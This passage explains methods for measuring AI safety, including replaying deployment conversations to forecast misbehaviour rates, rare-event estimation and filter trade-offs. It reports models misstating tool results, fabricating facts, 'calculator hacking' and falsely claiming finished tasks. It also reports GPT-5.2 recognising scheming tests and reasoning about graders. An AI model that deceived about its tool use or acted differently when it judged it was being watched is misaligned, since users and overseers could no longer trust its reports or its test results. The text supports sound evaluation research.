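There is also a reward of 0.2, which the paper describes in two ways. Its formula gives the reward in every case except a false alarm, while its text gives it for a correct alarm. A reader can work out which version fits the results from a monitor that raises alarms at random, since it should reject safe and unsafe answers equally often. For LLaMA, this monitor had an SG of 0.12, an RH of 0.13 and an AC of 0.72, so it rejected 48% of the unsafe answers. Let $w$ be the share of all answers that are safe but rejected. If only correct alarms earn the reward, then

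$$AC=2w-0.2\,SG$$

and $w$ is 0.372, or 50% of the safe answers. The other version gives 56%. For Alpaca, the random monitor rejected 49% of the unsafe answers, and the two versions give 47% and 67% for the safe ones. The version in the text clearly fits better.

On that reading, the AC values of 1.39 and 1.53 correspond to 0.72 and 0.78 on the 0-to-1 scale used so far. The monitor rejected about 96% of both LLaMA's safe answers and its unsafe ones. Xie and colleagues suggest it as a first choice for question answering when safety is very important, but its SG of 0.24 is almost what a monitor that rejected everything would achieve. The reward also means that a monitor with an AC of zero can still raise false alarms. If a quarter of the answers are unsafe and a monitor catches them all, it can wrongly reject 2.5% of all answers and still have an AC of zero.

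### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer whose earlier model is already in service has a better source of inputs in users' recent conversations with that model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI pick user messages at random from such conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and let the new model write the next response. A language model then checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses with each kind is the forecast. The researchers tested this method on four releases of GPT-5 models by applying the same checks to real conversations with each new model after its release.

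The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. The team finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at how it had behaved in use.

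| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 forecasts.

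An obvious alternative to the replay forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. The replay forecast was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. Over three releases, the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

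To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that a change in what users asked could not explain any gap between the replayed and real rates. Most of the largest errors came from that gap, which probably arose because the replay software differed from the live system. Without this gap, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Selection bias from using the previous model's conversations was therefore fairly small, at least for these releases.

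Comparing the forecast with the later measurement cannot reveal label error, because the same judge produces both. If the judge misses half of all fabricated facts each time, the two figures can match even though both are half the true rate.

Rates also varied while a model was in service, and the typical variation was larger than the typical difference between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

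Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its actions change what it sees next. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model imitated the responses of the tools the agent called. Another model compared a real session with an imitated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

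OpenAI also looks for misbehaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsens. Like a log of hard braking, these conversations help find problems but do not show how often misbehaviour occurs in use.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually cannot see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five OpenAI models and compared the resulting misalignment rates with those in deployment.

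For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of about 11. In a matching comparison on three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Estimates this accurate can help tell common problems from rare ones, but they can't show that a behaviour stays below a limit unless the estimate is far below that limit.

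The six categories most closely related to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times as large as those of the other categories. WildChat contains few such conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge ranked the models almost identically, but it was also from OpenAI, so the agreement does not rule out that both favour OpenAI's models.

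### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. With over a billion people using AI, such a failure could still happen many times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test query. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has a probability of producing a given behaviour, even if no observed answer shows it. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or compute it directly if the behaviour is one specific answer.

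Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, so the formula makes it shrink by a third again with every further factor of ten. It becomes 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000, where the riskiest query would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. The result is sensitive to the starting values. If $Q(1{,}000)$ were about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall to 0.3%.

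Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific answer, which can miss other harmful answers.

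The method requires test queries and real queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by splitting one collection of generated queries, so their error figures do not include any selection bias. A forecast for the riskiest query indicates whether a failure is likely to appear, whereas RH depends on the average over all queries.

Other methods measure the probability for a single query more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples answers from an altered model that fails more often, then applies importance weights to estimate the original model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach for events as rare as one in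 a billion, on two small models. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

An accurate failure rate for one wording of a request is weak evidence of the failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested models, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one wording has a failure rate of one in a million and another has a rate of one in a thousand. If 1% of users choose the second wording, the overall rate is about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of the failures come from those users. Even a precise estimate for the first wording alone would be too low by a factor of 11. Angell and colleagues did not have a sample of natural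 requests, and they recommend modelling what ordinary users ask.

A distribution of prompts can also be artificial. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts from the vocabulary of a second model and look for extremely long or repetitive answers. They estimate the probability of these rare answers in stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme 10% of cases, and a fifth of those left after three stages exceed the threshold for length or repetition, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.2=0.0002$. They needed as few as 200 answers, but the results varied considerably with the model that supplied the vocabulary. They describe the estimates as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

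### False refusals and missed harms from different sources

Developers have plenty of ordinary requests but few harmful ones, so it is convenient to measure a filter's false refusals on ordinary traffic and its missed harms on prompts written for the purpose. The industry benchmark *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) supplies single prompts designed to elicit dangerous or undesirable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Language models judge the answers, and people check a small percentage. The grade measures how well a chatbot resists those prompts, but not how often users send similar ones.

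Suppose that, on a constructed set, a filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of ordinary requests and lets through 10% of harmful answers. These rates can't be added directly, because the first is a share of ordinary requests and the second is a share of harmful answers. The earlier prevalence formulas convert both to shares of all requests in operation. If a share $h$ of those requests would lead to a harmful answer without the filter, RH is $0.1h$ and AC is $0.005(1-h)$.

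| $h$ | RH | AC | 100 × RH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.00495 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.0050 | 0.001 |

The last column applies if one missed harm is as bad as 100 false refusals. The two test results are the same in both rows. In the first row, missed harms are in total about 20 times as bad as false refusals, so the developer should make the filter stricter. In the second row, false refusals are in total five times as bad as missed harms.

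Knowing $h$ would still not be enough, because the 10% may not apply to the harmful requests that users actually send. Williams and colleagues provide figures for GPT-5.4 that show how different the two sources can be:

| Kind of content | Unsafe answers to difficult prompts | Unsafe responses in service, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

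Unsafe answers were 2.5 times as common for violence as for sexual content on the difficult prompts, but only an eighth as common in service. A developer who used the ratio of service rate to test rate for violence to predict the service rate for sexual content would therefore underestimate it by a factor of about 20. No conversion factor can work for non-violent wrongdoing, because there were no failures in the test.

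A developer could estimate both RH and AC on one scale from a random sample of real traffic, if people or a reliable judge checked both the refused and the answered requests. The 0.5% figure also depends on such a check, because some refusals in ordinary traffic are justified. If harmful requests are rare, the developer can oversample suspicious conversations and correct for the oversampling with known weights.

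### Models that recognise a test

A constructed test can also be unrepresentative because the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses in several tests, in real use and in replayed conversations. They then gave each complete record to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the record came from a test.

| Source | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
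| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Six groups of tests | 98.9% to 100% |

This is similar to training a classifier to distinguish an evaluation set from operation. For the tests of whether a model would scheme against its developers, the difference between 99.99% and 5.38% means the total variation distance from real use is at least 0.946. The near-identical figures for replayed and real conversations are encouraging, although they don't prove the two distributions match. The copy's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

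A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and noticing one may not change what it does. The researchers therefore also had a language model read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. GPT-5.2 stated that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming tests but only 0.018% of real conversations. Another monitor looked for reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how much that reasoning influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real use.

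Whether a case looks like a test to the model can be treated as an operating condition, like fog. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it takes for tests and in 1% of the others. If it recognises 99% of test cases and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the measured rate is 0.11%, while the rate in use is 0.96%. Matching the topics and length of the prompts to real traffic would not remove this error. Reweighting the cases by whether the model took them for tests could in principle, but a set of 1,000 would contain only about ten that it did not recognise, and those ten would carry 95% of the weight.

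The bias can also make the estimate of misbehaviour too high, because a model may misbehave more in a test if it is trying to satisfy a grader. The figures from GPT-5.2's written reasoning may also understate how often it recognised a test, because they count only the cases where it wrote this down.
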